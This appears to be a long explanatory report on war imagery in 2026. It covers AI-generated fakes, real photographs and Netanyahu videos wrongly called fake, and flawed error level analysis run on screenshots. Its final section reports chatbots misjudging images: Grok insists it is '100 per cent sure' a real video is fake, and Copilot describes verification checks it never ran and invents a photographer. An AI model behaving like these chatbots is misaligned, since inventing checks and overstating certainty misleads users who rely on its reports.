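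Iran's embassy in Austria posted an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. The EBU reported that Spanish fact-checkers found it was made with Google's AI, using SynthID, a tool that looks for the invisible watermark Google adds to such images. In June, thousands of people shared an AI-generated picture of an Iranian footballer holding up a pink school bag. Players had paid a very similar tribute in March, and real photographs of it exist, according to Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*.

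There was enough evidence that children had died without these pictures. Rescuers had found real backpacks, drawings and worksheets in the rubble, and journalists had verified videos of the bodies. The writer in New Lines Magazine mentions a bloodstained backpack among the images that followed the strike, but the description doesn't make clear whether it was a real bag or the embassy's fake.

A fake picture of a real event can help people who deny the event. They can correctly show that the schoolbag picture is AI-generated, then suggest that the rest of the evidence is no more reliable. That doesn't follow, because the schoolbag picture has no bearing on whether a missile hit the school. It can still persuade people, since few viewers will check each picture separately.

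Real pictures are easier to dismiss when they are posted with fake ones. MEAWW's *Is image of 165 Iranian schoolgirls killed in US-Israel attack real?* describes an X post that combined the AI-generated funeral picture with two aerial shots of the graves. Viewers who learned that the funeral picture was fake had good reason to wonder about the aerial shots, because the person who posted them had either not noticed the difference or not cared. The embassy's mistake was worse in this respect because embassies belong to the foreign ministry, so the same institution published a fake picture of a schoolbag and an authentic photograph of the graves within days of each other.

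HonestReporting, a pro-Israel group that monitors the media, used the schoolbag image in this way. Its article presented the image as part of a disinformation campaign for the Iranian government and criticised Western outlets for not mentioning how close the school was to the Revolutionary Guard's buildings. The article's points about the image and the location were fair, but neither shows who fired the missile or how many children died.

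Fakes can't explain every denial, though. According to Alimardani and Rigot, people began calling the graves photograph fake immediately, and many of them already opposed the Iranian government. They may have dismissed it only because of the minister who posted it. The government had itself dismissed evidence of its violence as a foreign fabrication for years.

Alimardani and Rigot call the wider effect "ambient uncertainty", a term from shirin anlen of WITNESS. No single fake explains this general doubt about all images. In their view, it lets every party "dismiss documented evidence as fake" and leaves the victims to prove that the deaths and grief are real. The families in Minab could do little to prove it. The Associated Press reported that they feared retribution for speaking out, and the authorities were said to be detaining people who tried to contact foreign media.

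## How was image analysis used to call real photographs fake?

In March 2026, social media users backed two false accusations with pictures that looked like the output of scientific tools. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps", which were probably fabricated, to discredit photographs of an air strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. Eight days after the strike, another account used error level analysis, a compression test, against a New York Times photograph of a crowd in the city's Enghelab Square. The test is a real method, but the account ran it on screenshots, which could not have given a useful answer.

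### The photographs from Niloofar Square

The strike hit Niloofar Square at about 9 pm on 1 March, when its restaurants and shops were open. Amnesty International's *Deadly US-Israeli strikes on densely populated Tehran neighbourhoods must be independently investigated* (2026) reports at least 20 civilian deaths. The attack destroyed a police station, which was probably the target, and damaged homes, shops and a boys' school. Neither the United States nor Israel confirmed carrying it out.

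Erfan Kouchari photographed the scene for the Student News Network, a state-linked Iranian outlet. The photo agencies Parspix and ABACA distributed his pictures, and newspapers including the Guardian and the Telegraph published them. Soon afterwards, an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted what they called heatmap overlays of the photographs, along with answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press, the user concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images."

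A heatmap shows numbers as colours. In image forensics, a program typically calculates a score for each small region of a photograph and colours the region accordingly, for example blue for a low score and red for a high one. An analyst can then check what the red regions show, such as the outline of a figure that someone pasted in. To interpret the colours, the analyst needs to know what the score measures.

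Two experts examined the heatmaps for Tech Policy Press. Nikos Sarris, a senior researcher at the media verification group MeVer, found that the coloured areas did not mark any meaningful flaw in the pictures. He added that detectors for AI-generated images typically assess the whole picture. Maps of local flaws are more common for detecting older kinds of manipulation, such as painting over part of a photograph in Photoshop.

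İlke Demir, who founded a startup that works on tracing the origins of content, believed the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Demir pointed to the legend, which read "Low / High / Map", even though "map" is not a value on a colour scale.

Demir's observation is stronger evidence than Sarris's, because a working program has no reason to label its scale that way, while Sarris described what detectors usually do. Neither expert could show how the user had made the pictures. The user could have answered both by naming the program, so that others could run it on the same photographs. The chatbot answers added little evidence, since chatbots often get such questions wrong, as Grok did with the pictures from Minab.

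On 2 March, Kouchari responded by posting versions of the disputed pictures on Instagram, labelled "Original" and "Edited". Both showed a young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas in identical positions. The originals were flat and naturally lit, while the edited versions looked heavily processed. He predicted in the caption that even the raw photographs and "hundreds of other proofs" would not persuade his accusers. The post received 615 likes before he deleted it.

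His comparison suggests that editing, rather than fabrication, might have made the published pictures look artificial. Some editing filters use AI to enhance a photograph, which can confuse automated detectors, but shirin anlen and Mahsa Alimardani concluded in their article that the edits had not changed what these pictures meant. The comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because Instagram displays compressed copies instead of the camera's own files, and a forger could make a flat-looking version of a fake.

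A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, provided better evidence. Also working for Parspix and ABACA, he photographed the same scene seconds later from a different position, and his pictures show other victims. To fake both sets, someone would have had to invent the same place from two angles with consistent surroundings.

The two photographers worked for the same agencies, so they were not fully independent of each other. An agency credit alone also proves little, since DW found that an image credited to SalamPix/ABACA, supposedly showing the aftermath of a missile strike in Tehran, was AI-generated. Amnesty International's evidence does not depend on either photographer. Its researchers verified videos of rescue workers clearing rubble at the collapsed police station, and of damage up to about 100 metres away. Satellite images show the station standing on 1 March and in ruins on 6 March. This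 establishes that the strike happened, and the photographers' matching views make it very likely that Kouchari's pictures show its aftermath.

Amnesty published its findings in September, but Vakili's photographs already existed when the heatmaps spread. Anlen and Alimardani argue that the heatmaps "did not need to be convincing", because many viewers already distrusted outlets with ties to the state, as in the earlier cases. They also point to a newer grievance. In January, Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters, and nobody had the means to document those deaths the way state media documented deaths from foreign air strikes. They do not measure how many people the heatmaps persuaded.

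### The crowd in Enghelab Square

On 9 March, Arash Khamooshi photographed a huge crowd celebrating the announcement of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The New York Times published the picture. The same day, an X account named the "Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute" (ERFI) posted a thread calling the picture "manufactured" and "fabricated".

ERFI based its case on three supposed signs of manipulation, quoted in TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*. The noise, or fine grain, looked uniform across the crowd. The values around the fountain were unusually clean. The density of the flags was "suspiciously consistent", which ERFI took as a hint that someone had copied and pasted them. The thread also included results from error level analysis and a colourful image called a normal map.

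Other conservative accounts repeated the accusation, and some also claimed that the photograph dated from 2020. A test for digital editing can't settle that claim, because a photograph from 2020 could be unedited. The commentators Eyal Yakoby, Mark Levin and Sana Ebrahimi said the newspaper was spreading Iranian government propaganda by publishing the picture. How much prominence to give a pro-government rally is a fair question for an editor, but it has no bearing on whether the crowd was there. Tech Policy Press describes a "coordinated discrediting effort", though several accounts can repeat a claim without coordinating.

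Two days later, Times spokesperson Nicole Taylor replied that the photograph was genuine and that Khamooshi had taken it on 9 March. She said ERFI had "dishonestly" based its analysis on a re-posted copy and had misread the ordinary effects of image compression. She also said the Times does not use AI to generate or manipulate images that represent real events. The newspaper's assurance about its own photograph is not independent evidence, but outsiders could check her criticisms of ERFI's method.

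Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigates online deception, found that the error was worse than the Times had described. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* that ERFI had run at least some of its tests on screenshots of an Instagram post, which included parts of Instagram's interface around the photograph. Silverman called the result "forensic cosplay", meaning image analysis that looks technical but has no validity as evidence.

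Silverman also looked into the institute. It listed an Australia-based scientist with a PhD as a co-founder, but it seemed to exist only on X and on a since-deleted Google Sites page. The scientist did not reply to Silverman.

The first post in the thread had more than 600,000 views. Screenshots of the analysis also spread on Instagram and other platforms popular with the Iranian diaspora. Many people there had already accepted the conclusion by the time the Times replied, according to anlen and Alimardani, who give no survey or count to support this.

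ERFI later deleted the posts that called the picture manufactured or fabricated, and suggested that it had only been reminding the media to verify images. The deletion suggests that whoever ran the account knew by then that the claim could not be defended, but not that they knew this on 9 March. Silverman attributed the episode to a lack of expertise and to the rewards for attracting attention online. Tuquero (2026) also judged the photograph authentic in PolitiFact's *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*.

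### How error level analysis works

Error level analysis looks for parts of a picture that someone has changed since it was last saved. Neal Krawetz, a computer security specialist, presented it at a conference in 2007. It became popular after Pete Ringwood launched a free website in 2010 where anyone could try it on a picture. Krawetz's company replaced that site with FotoForensics in 2012. According to FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site only displays raw data and leaves users to interpret it.

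The method depends on how the JPEG format makes files smaller. Software that saves a JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with a set of numbers, some for broad areas of tone and others for fine detail. It then rounds those numbers. Coarser rounding makes the file smaller but loses more of the picture.

Suppose the software rounds every number to the nearest multiple of 10. A value of 37 becomes 40, an error of 3. If someone opens the picture and saves it again with the same setting, 40 stays at 40 and the error is 0. If a forger then pastes in a patch from another picture containing a value of 52, the next save changes that value to 50 but leaves the area around the patch unchanged.

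| | Value before saving | Value after saving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original area, first save | 37 | 40 | 3 |
| Original area, second save | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| New patch, its first save | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| New patch, its second save | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An analysis tool makes this difference visible. It saves a copy of the suspect picture at a known quality, such as 95 percent, and subtracts one version from the other, pixel by pixel. The differences are too small to see, so the tool amplifies them. If it multiplies them by 20, the original area stays at 0, which is black, and the new patch rises from 2 to 40, which is dark grey.

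In real pictures, even untouched areas change slightly because the tool's quality setting rarely matches the one used for the last save. Sharp edges and busy textures also change more than smooth surfaces and usually look brighter. FotoForensics' *Error Level Analysis* therefore advises comparing edges with edges and surfaces with surfaces. A bright edge is normal, but one far brighter than all similar edges deserves a closer look.

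The method can work well under good conditions. In *A Picture's Worth*, Krawetz (2008) describes editing a photograph of a bookshelf that he had already saved at 75 percent quality. He copied some of the books and added a toy dinosaur, and the analysis highlighted both changes.

The analysis worked less well on a famous hoax picture from after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which shows a tourist on the roof of the World Trade Center as a plane approaches. It highlighted the date stamp, a stripe on the plane's nose and small changes to the man. It did not highlight the rest of the plane, which the forger had also added, because people had saved the picture too many times since. As the last row of the table shows, another save brings the patch's error to 0 as well, so the patch looks like everything else.

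### Why a screenshot was useless

A photograph on a news organisation's Instagram account has usually been adjusted and saved by the photographer or an editor, resized for the web, and compressed again by Instagram. A phone then scales it to fit the screen, and a screenshot records those scaled pixels instead of the image file.

Scaling causes much of the distortion. Software shrinks or enlarges a picture by blending neighbouring pixels. In the simplified example, blending a value of 40 with a value of 50 gives 45, which is not a multiple of 10. The next save therefore changes it by 5, more than the forged patch changed. The untouched part of the picture could then look more suspicious than a real forgery. After scaling, the 8-by-8 blocks also no longer line up with the blocks from earlier saves.

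ERFI's screenshots included Instagram's text and icons as well as the photograph. The text and icons have hard edges and did not go through the same series of saves as the picture, so a test that compares levels of compression will find differences between them. FotoForensics' *Common Analysis Mistakes* advises against analysing screenshots ("don't do it"). According to the page, the results probably describe the screen and the software that captured it, and are unlikely to reveal changes hidden in the source picture.

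EBU's *Unmasking image manipulation with EXIF data & ELA*, a guide for journalists, also recommends saving the original file instead of taking a screenshot. However, FotoForensics warns that Safari on an iPhone or iPad strips out a picture's metadata (the information stored with it about the camera and the time) and recompresses the picture before uploading it. A user may therefore test Safari's copy while believing it is the original photograph.

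### What the method cannot show on an original file

ERFI's argument would have failed even with a better file, because two of its three observations fit an authentic photograph just as well as a fake. According to FotoForensics, an unmodified JPEG should have roughly the same error level throughout, so a uniform texture across a crowd is not a sign of forgery. Smooth surfaces give low values, so clean values around the fountain would also be normal if that area was smoother than the people and flags around it.

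The method is also poorly suited to testing whether a whole picture is AI-generated. It detects regions that have a different save history from the rest of the image. An image generator produces the entire picture at once, and the software saves it as a whole, so there may be no such region to find. A uniform result would therefore not have shown that the photograph was authentic, nor would an uneven one have shown that a generator made it.

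Even when a region stands out, the analysis does not show why. Someone may have pasted in a person, sharpened a face, or only brightened a wall. Photoshop can automatically sharpen edges when a user saves a picture, which raises the error levels even if no one meant to deceive. In one FotoForensics example, someone had whitened the background of a studio photograph of a dancer and brightened parts of her red headdress. The analysis detected these changes, but the dancer was real. Kouchari's heavily processed photographs might well produce a suspicious-looking result for similar reasons.

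Error level analysis cannot verify a photograph's date, location or caption. It can also miss a forgery. When Krawetz examined a skilful fake that placed Admiral Ackbar, a character from *Star Wars*, in a photograph of President George W. Bush visiting an American intelligence agency, the test showed nothing unusual.

Experts had long worried that amateurs would misuse tools like these. A developer told the New Statesman that he and Hany Farid had demonstrated software that automatically marked areas someone might have copied within an image. They decided not to release it because they thought novices might draw the wrong conclusions from it.

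### Why the normal map detected nothing

A normal map is an image used to make 3D graphics, for example in video games. "Normal" is the mathematical word for a line at right angles to a surface. The map's colours record which way each point on a surface faces. A graphics program uses those directions to calculate how light should fall, so a flat wall can look like rough brick.

A photograph does not record which way surfaces face, so software that turns one into a normal map usually estimates this from changes in brightness, treating each change as a slope. If three neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100, 100 and 180, the software treats the first two as level and puts a steep rise before the third. A white stripe on a flat, dark flag therefore becomes a ridge. The resulting map shows the photograph's edges in bright colours.

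The software makes the same calculation whether the pixels came from a camera or an image generator. A normal map has no score or threshold for judging whether a picture is fake. ERFI had again used a screenshot, so the map could also show the edges of Instagram's interface as slopes.

A real forensic technique looks similar. In his 2008 paper, Krawetz used colours to show the direction in which brightness increased around each pixel. Camera noise made the colours in real photographs uneven, while computer graphics of the time often looked unnaturally smooth. The method also showed that the light on Admiral Ackbar did not match the light on the people around him.

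Krawetz's work does not justify ERFI's use of a normal map, because he was looking for specific differences, either in fine camera noise or in the lighting of neighbouring figures. Scaling and recompression can destroy the noise, and his examples were computer graphics from before 2008, not pictures from modern image generators. ERFI would have had to find a comparable inconsistency in the crowd and show that authentic photographs processed the same way did not have it.

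### What a valid check would have needed

A valid check starts with a testable question. FotoForensics suggests asking whether a file is exactly as the camera saved it, rather than "Is this picture fake?", which covers too many possibilities, from AI generation to a wrong date. If the answer is no, that shows only that someone resaved or edited the file, which is routine at newspapers, and the analyst must still find out what changed.

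For the Enghelab Square photograph, the analyst would need Khamooshi's original file, with its metadata, and ideally the frames he took just before and after. An image generator can make one convincing picture, but a consistent series in which people and flags move naturally from one frame to the next is harder to fake. The analyst would also have to name the tools and settings used so that others could repeat the work.

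The test also needs a comparison. ERFI could have posted a known authentic crowd photograph on Instagram, taken a screenshot of it and run the same analysis. If the same textures and clean areas appeared, they could not be evidence of forgery.

The copy-and-paste accusation was easier to test than the impression that the flags were evenly spread, because readers could look for two identical flags. Readers could make a similar check in 2008, when Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a photograph that appeared to show four missiles taking off. iMediaEthics' *In an Iranian Image, a Missile Too Many* reproduces a New York Times illustration that circles two large sections closely matching other parts of the picture. Scientific American's *Is That Iranian Missile Photo a Fake?* reported that the Associated Press then obtained an almost identical photograph with only three missiles in the air and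 a launcher still on the ground.

Much of the best evidence is outside the image file. Silverman teaches in *Investigating AI-Generated and Manipulated Images* that finding an image's source, location and time is often the most important step. Investigators could match the fountain and buildings in Enghelab Square to maps, as Alt News did with the cemetery in Minab. Other recordings of the rally from the same day would counter the claim that the picture dated from 2020.

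The evidence is stronger for Kouchari's pictures than for the crowd photograph. His pictures have support from a second photographer, and satellite images confirm the destruction around him. The case for the crowd photograph rests mainly on a named photographer and the Times's account of when he took it, which PolitiFact accepted. That is still good evidence, and ERFI's analysis did not weaken it. At most, the screenshots showed that the test was inconclusive.

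## Why were real videos from Israel called fake?

In the second week of the war, a rumour spread that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead and that the Israeli government was hiding it with AI-generated videos. He was alive, and the videos were authentic. When he posted new recordings to end the rumour, users searched those for signs of AI too. Many of the people who called the videos fake distrusted Israel's government, just as distrust of Iran's government had led people to dismiss the pictures from Minab and Tehran.

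### How the death rumour began

False reports of an attack on Netanyahu were circulating by the second day of the war. *Video of missiles striking Netanyahu's headquarters and residence is AI-generated* (Tabassum, 2026) describes a fake that a Facebook user posted on 1 March. The larger wave began on 9 March, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026). Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had relayed Scott Ritter's comments about an attack on Netanyahu's home. Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, was speaking on a Russian-backed channel.

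Other posts shared a video of a house on fire and claimed that a missile had killed Netanyahu's brother Iddo. EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires* traced the video to Galloway, New Jersey, where someone had posted it on 10 February, before the war.

Several real events then seemed to fit the story. Two American envoys cancelled a visit to Israel planned for 10 March, and Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting on 11 March. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, left a Sky News interview because the president wanted to see him. A post sharing the clip with the words "Netanyahu is dead" got 8.3 million views. Bessent had come back and said that the president was "in great spirits".

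There was also fabricated evidence. In an AI-generated video of a man resembling Netanyahu on a pile of rubble, two rescue workers merged into each other and another vanished. A fake screenshot showed the prime minister's office saying that officials were trying to "establish contact" with him.

Israel's military censor forbids journalists from broadcasting images of military sites hit by enemy missiles. EBU Spotlight suggests this helped rumours of hidden damage spread. People who believed in a cover-up could treat the lack of news reports as further proof of one.

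The monitoring tool Rolli IQ found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times between 9 and 17 March on X, Bluesky, Reddit, YouTube, Threads and Facebook, according to Tuquero. This shows that people discussed the rumour a great deal, but not how many believed it. The count would include posts saying "there is no evidence that Netanyahu is dead", and one person could post the phrase many times. A search for an English phrase also misses posts in Farsi, Arabic and Hebrew, and this one did not cover TikTok, Instagram or Telegram. The figure also doesn't measure how often people called a video AI-generated, which they could do without mentioning a death.

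### The "six fingers" at the press briefing

On 12 March, Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the war began. Users shared a blurry still from the video in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. According to *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), they reasoned that six fingers meant the video was AI-generated, and that Netanyahu was therefore dead. Even if the video had been AI-generated, it would have been weak evidence of his death, because a government might also fake a speech by a leader who was ill or in hiding.

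*Mystery of Netanyahu's AI Speech, Disappearance Unraveled* (2026), from the Iranian outlet Eghtesad Online, described Netanyahu's speech as AI-generated. It quoted the former British MP George Galloway, who asked on 13 March why Israel had released an "AI speech" and where Netanyahu was.

*No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026) found that the full recording shows five fingers on each hand throughout. Light on the edge of Netanyahu's palm probably made part of it look like another finger. Low-quality copies made the effect worse, according to *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

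Netanyahu spoke with reporters by video link during the briefing, which several news organisations covered. This is better evidence that the footage is real than the fingers are, because a fake would have had to respond to those reporters without any of them noticing.

Users saw a similar "glitch" in a speech that Israel broadcast live, in which Netanyahu's shirt cuff kept appearing and disappearing. In a fact-check for Lead Stories, *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated*, Thompson (2026) explains that jacket sleeves ride up when a person reaches forward.

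### The café, the ring and the ambassador

On 15 March, Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café in the hills outside Jerusalem. An aide tells him that people online say he is dead. He replies that he is crazy about coffee, a pun on the Hebrew word for "dead", which is also slang for "crazy about". He then offers to let viewers count his fingers and holds up both hands.

Users soon raised new objections. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) quotes people who complained that the cup stayed full and the leaf drawn in the foam stayed intact after a large sip, and that the shelves were at an odd angle. Others thought the footage was old because a receipt or a screen on the counter seemed to show the year 2024 and the guards wore face masks, as people had during the Covid pandemic.

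Members of the unit that protects Israeli leaders have worn masks like these before to hide their identities, according to Nilsson-Julien. The open-source analyst Tal Hagin told her that sharper copies of the video clearly show the year 2026.

Netanyahu posted a second video on 16 March, in which he chats and poses for pictures with people outdoors. Users noticed that a ring on his finger seemed to vanish as he moved. Chowdhury attributes this to compression blur or dropped frames. That is plausible, because compression discards fine detail and can easily erase a small ring on a moving hand, but Chowdhury does not report testing the explanation.

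A third video, from 17 March, showed Netanyahu with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said the president had asked him to check that Netanyahu was okay. "Yes, I'm alive," Netanyahu replied, and held up his hands again to show five fingers on each.

### The evidence that the café video was real

The café posted its own photographs and videos of the visit. It also gave Reuters surveillance footage from that day, according to The Online Citizen. In a report carried by Shepparton News, Reuters matched the interior to older pictures and used the café's posts to confirm the date. Tuquero similarly compared the interior with a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025, and the beams and shelves matched.

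The interior in the video matches old pictures of the café, but a forger could have copied the room from those pictures. The café's own recordings are stronger evidence, because they come from other cameras and someone outside the prime minister's office published them. Anyone who still called the video fake had to believe that the café's staff were lying and had faked their recordings too.

Hany Farid's company GetReal analysed the video's sound and picture and found no sign of AI. Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, sent the video to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. None found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools flagged pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts blamed the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the smooth skin and blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait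 mode.

V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University analysed the videos and got mixed results. Tuquero does not report which tests gave which results, so it is hard to say how serious the disagreement was. They did confirm that the date on the café's terminal was in 2026. This disproves the claim that the footage was from 2024, but it can't rule out AI, since a generated video could show any date.

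Detection software gave mixed results, so the case that the video is real shouldn't depend on it. But those results do little to weaken the other evidence, because detectors can misread real videos. If the video were fake, the café's photographs would need another explanation.

### What Grok told people

On 13 March, Grok told X users that Netanyahu's hand "clearly shows six fingers" and that it had found no matching video from a mainstream outlet. The Israeli government's press office had put the full briefing on YouTube. Users made the mistake about the fingers first, but people who doubted the claim could now get what looked like independent confirmation from Grok.

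Grok also called the café video AI-generated and, when a user questioned this, said it was "100 per cent sure", according to NDTV. It cited coffee that did not move and poor lip-syncing. It also argued that a prime minister would not casually discuss covert operations in a public café, which is a guess about how politicians behave.

Another of Grok's reasons was that "the original post" described the clip as unreleased AI technology. If that post came from someone accusing Netanyahu of fakery, Grok was using the accusation as evidence that the clip was fake.

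Grok later acknowledged that Netanyahu had visited a real café and that it had based its earlier answers on the viral clip. By then, users could already quote its confident verdicts. Community Notes added to the problem, including one that called the outdoor video fake, citing the vanishing ring.

Tasnim published an article on 16 March titled "New Video of Netanyahu Proves Fake". It listed supposed flaws in the café video and included a screenshot of an AI detector's result. Hagin told Nilsson-Julien that such detectors may flag a hand simply because its position is statistically unusual.

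### Why more video did not help

A video can't prove its own authenticity to viewers who doubt video in general. Someone who believes that Israel can produce perfect fakes of Netanyahu would expect to see new videos of him whether he was alive or dead, so another one gives them no reason to change their mind. They take any flaw in it as proof of AI, and if they find none, they conclude that the fake is a good one.

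Flaws are also easy to find in real footage. A one-minute video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames. If one frame in a thousand looked odd, every minute of real footage would contain about two odd frames, and thousands of people were looking for them. An odd frame is therefore weak evidence of AI unless the same fault is much rarer in real videos with the same compression than in AI-generated ones.

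Counting fingers used to be a useful test because older image generators often drew hands badly. PolitiFact pointed out that AI tools had improved past that mistake by March 2026. The test now catches fewer fakes, while awkward angles and blurry copies still make real hands look wrong. Five fingers also prove little, since a modern generator can draw them. Netanyahu accepted the finger test when he held up his hands, and his accusers then pointed to the coffee instead.

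Hagin told Chowdhury that when users learned one clue was wrong, they moved on to the next without questioning the rest of their analysis. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, called this "poorly grounded forensic scepticism", in which people examine images closely without understanding how cameras, compression or AI produce them. ERFI made a more technical version of the same mistake when it ran tests on screenshots of the Enghelab Square photograph.

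Netanyahu's own account had given people a better reason for suspicion by posting his AI-voiced address to Iranians in Farsi on 1 March, less than two weeks before the press briefing. He urged them to take to the streets "in your millions" and overthrow their government, according to Ynet News' *Netanyahu addresses Iranians in Persian via AI*. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) reports that an Israeli-backed campaign had earlier used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to do the same. Citizen Lab researcher Alberto Fittarelli said that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive showed that the risk "cuts both ways".

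Hagin argues that it should take much more evidence to call a video on an official government account AI-generated than a random TikTok clip. The Farsi address weakens that presumption a little, because it shows that this account would post synthetic speech. But putting a living man's words into another language is very different from inventing a dead man's visit to a café. It is also unclear how much the address influenced anyone, since the accusations that Tuquero and The Online Citizen quote are about fingers, coffee and a ring, and none mentions the address.

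Chowdhury concludes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. The posts show that determined doubters stayed unconvinced, but nobody measured belief before and after each video. People persuaded by the café video had little reason to keep posting about it.

### The missile video from Tel Aviv

Viewers also called videos of Iranian missile strikes on Tel Aviv fake, but the best-known example is probably not real footage. Manara Magazine's *Seeing Isn't Believing* says many people dismissed a video of such strikes as AI-generated although it had been presented as genuine, and treats this as a refusal to believe the truth. Its source is a Reddit post about "brutal images from Israel" that show Iranian missiles "destroying everything in their path".

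In *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2026) examined a Facebook post with almost the same words. That post also said the footage "has been verified as genuine", but it was AI-generated. The Israeli flag was misshapen, and what seemed to be solar panels were warped. Atkinson traced the video to an Instagram account, where the caption included the instructions for the AI tool and a disclaimer that the clip was made for entertainment.

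The two posts had matching captions, but they may not have contained the same video. If the video was the same, the people who called it AI-generated were right, and Manara Magazine was wrong to count their claim as a false accusation.

Neither Atkinson nor EBU Spotlight records a case of real footage from Israel being dismissed as fake. The "Tel Aviv" videos they checked were AI-generated or showed somewhere else, like one of a burning station building in Glasgow. Iranian missiles hit Israel, and an Israeli research institute had counted 14 deaths by the second week of the war, so there was real destruction to film, and some viewers may well have dismissed authentic footage of it.

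Visual flaws can still help expose a fake. The flag and the solar panels gave Atkinson a reason to look for the source, and the maker's disclaimer then confirmed that the video was fake. An assurance in a caption that a video is real is much less reliable. The Journal reported that during the June 2025 war, Facebook users shared an AI-generated picture of missiles falling on a city with the words "This is not AI. This is Tel Aviv."

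## Why do chatbots and AI detectors get real footage wrong?

People who doubted a picture during the war often asked a chatbot such as Grok, Gemini or ChatGPT whether it was real, or uploaded it to an AI detector. A chatbot writes a plausible answer based on what it recognises in the picture and any text it finds online. A detector measures how closely the pixels resemble those of AI-generated pictures. Neither establishes whether the event happened, and they misjudge real footage for different reasons.

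### How a chatbot judges a picture

Alt News used reverse image search on the photograph of the Minab graves. This method turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for a match in a database.

Chatbots usually check a photograph by describing it in words, searching the web for those words, and refining the search until they reach an answer, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, which reports on tests that Columbia University's Tow Center ran in the summer of 2025. Many photographs can fit the same description. One version of ChatGPT misidentified a photograph of a house wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco as one from wartime Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" also described a picture from Kharkiv.

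A chatbot can also give one detail too much weight. Grok and the chatbot Perplexity both identified the European number plate and building style in a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. Perplexity correctly named Valencia, but Grok gave more weight to a T-shirt with the words "Venice Beach" and concluded that the picture showed Venice in Italy. Many chatbots made a similar mistake in a Bellingcat test published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. They based their answers on a Ferris wheel behind a Dutch beach hotel and named the wrong seaside town.

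Grok may have made the same kind of mistake with a real video from Tehran in March 2026, which showed rows of fire in drainage canals along a boulevard after Israeli strikes. Its replies to users misidentified the video as footage of the 2017 Skirball Fire beside a freeway in Los Angeles, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Both scenes had flames beside a road. Grok attributed the Persian signs in the video to editing.

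Users sent Grok footage of the 2017 fire for comparison, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to consider the Community Note. Grok replied that it had checked the BBC, Al Jazeera and AP again and found "no verified reports of oil flooding sewers in the exact scene shown." But news outlets rarely describe every clip of an event, especially in the first hours, so a lack of reports is weak evidence against a video's authenticity.

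GPT-5 made the same error in the Tow Center's test. It labeled a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated on the grounds that a thorough search had found no copy in reputable outlets. The picture had appeared widely in the press.

Chatbots can also describe checks that never took place. When the Tow Center gave Microsoft's Copilot a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot's answer described reading the camera's metadata, running three reverse image searches and consulting US copyright records. It gave the photographer's name as John Smith and the location as Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded file was a screenshot and contained no camera metadata. Language models learn to produce likely text, and an answer about verification is likely to include a list of checks, whether or not the software ran them.

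### How the question and other posts shape the answer

A false caption can lead a chatbot to a wrong answer about real footage. On 8 March, an X user posted a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv. When another user asked Grok about the video, it repeated the false location (Full Fact, *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026). Grok also misidentified a real photograph of the same fire as AI-generated.

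A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Factnameh reported that users asked Grok in English and Arabic about an AI-generated clip of missiles falling like rain. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but in Arabic it linked the clip to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of Poynter told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. He recommends asking it to read visible text or list the objects in a picture instead of asking questions like "Is this real?"

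Grok also uses posts on X as sources. According to one of its replies to a user, it prioritises recent posts that come from verified accounts or have high engagement. Chatbots' descriptions of their own methods are often wrong, so this reply is weak evidence, but data from the June 2025 war support it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined 312 of Grok's contradictory replies about the fake video of a bombed airport. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the replies described the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Afterwards, Grok's accuracy improved, and it cited the note 67 times when calling the video inauthentic.

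A correct note therefore helped, but false posts can affect the answer in the same way, as they apparently did with Grok's answers about the Minab school.

### What tests of chatbots have found

The Tow Center gave seven chatbot models ten authentic press photographs and asked for the location, date and source of each. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5 percent, had the right place, date and photographer. That is a strict standard, because people can confirm a picture is authentic without knowing who took it. Every model also called at least one real photograph AI-generated, which is more relevant to war footage. One version of ChatGPT did so with six.

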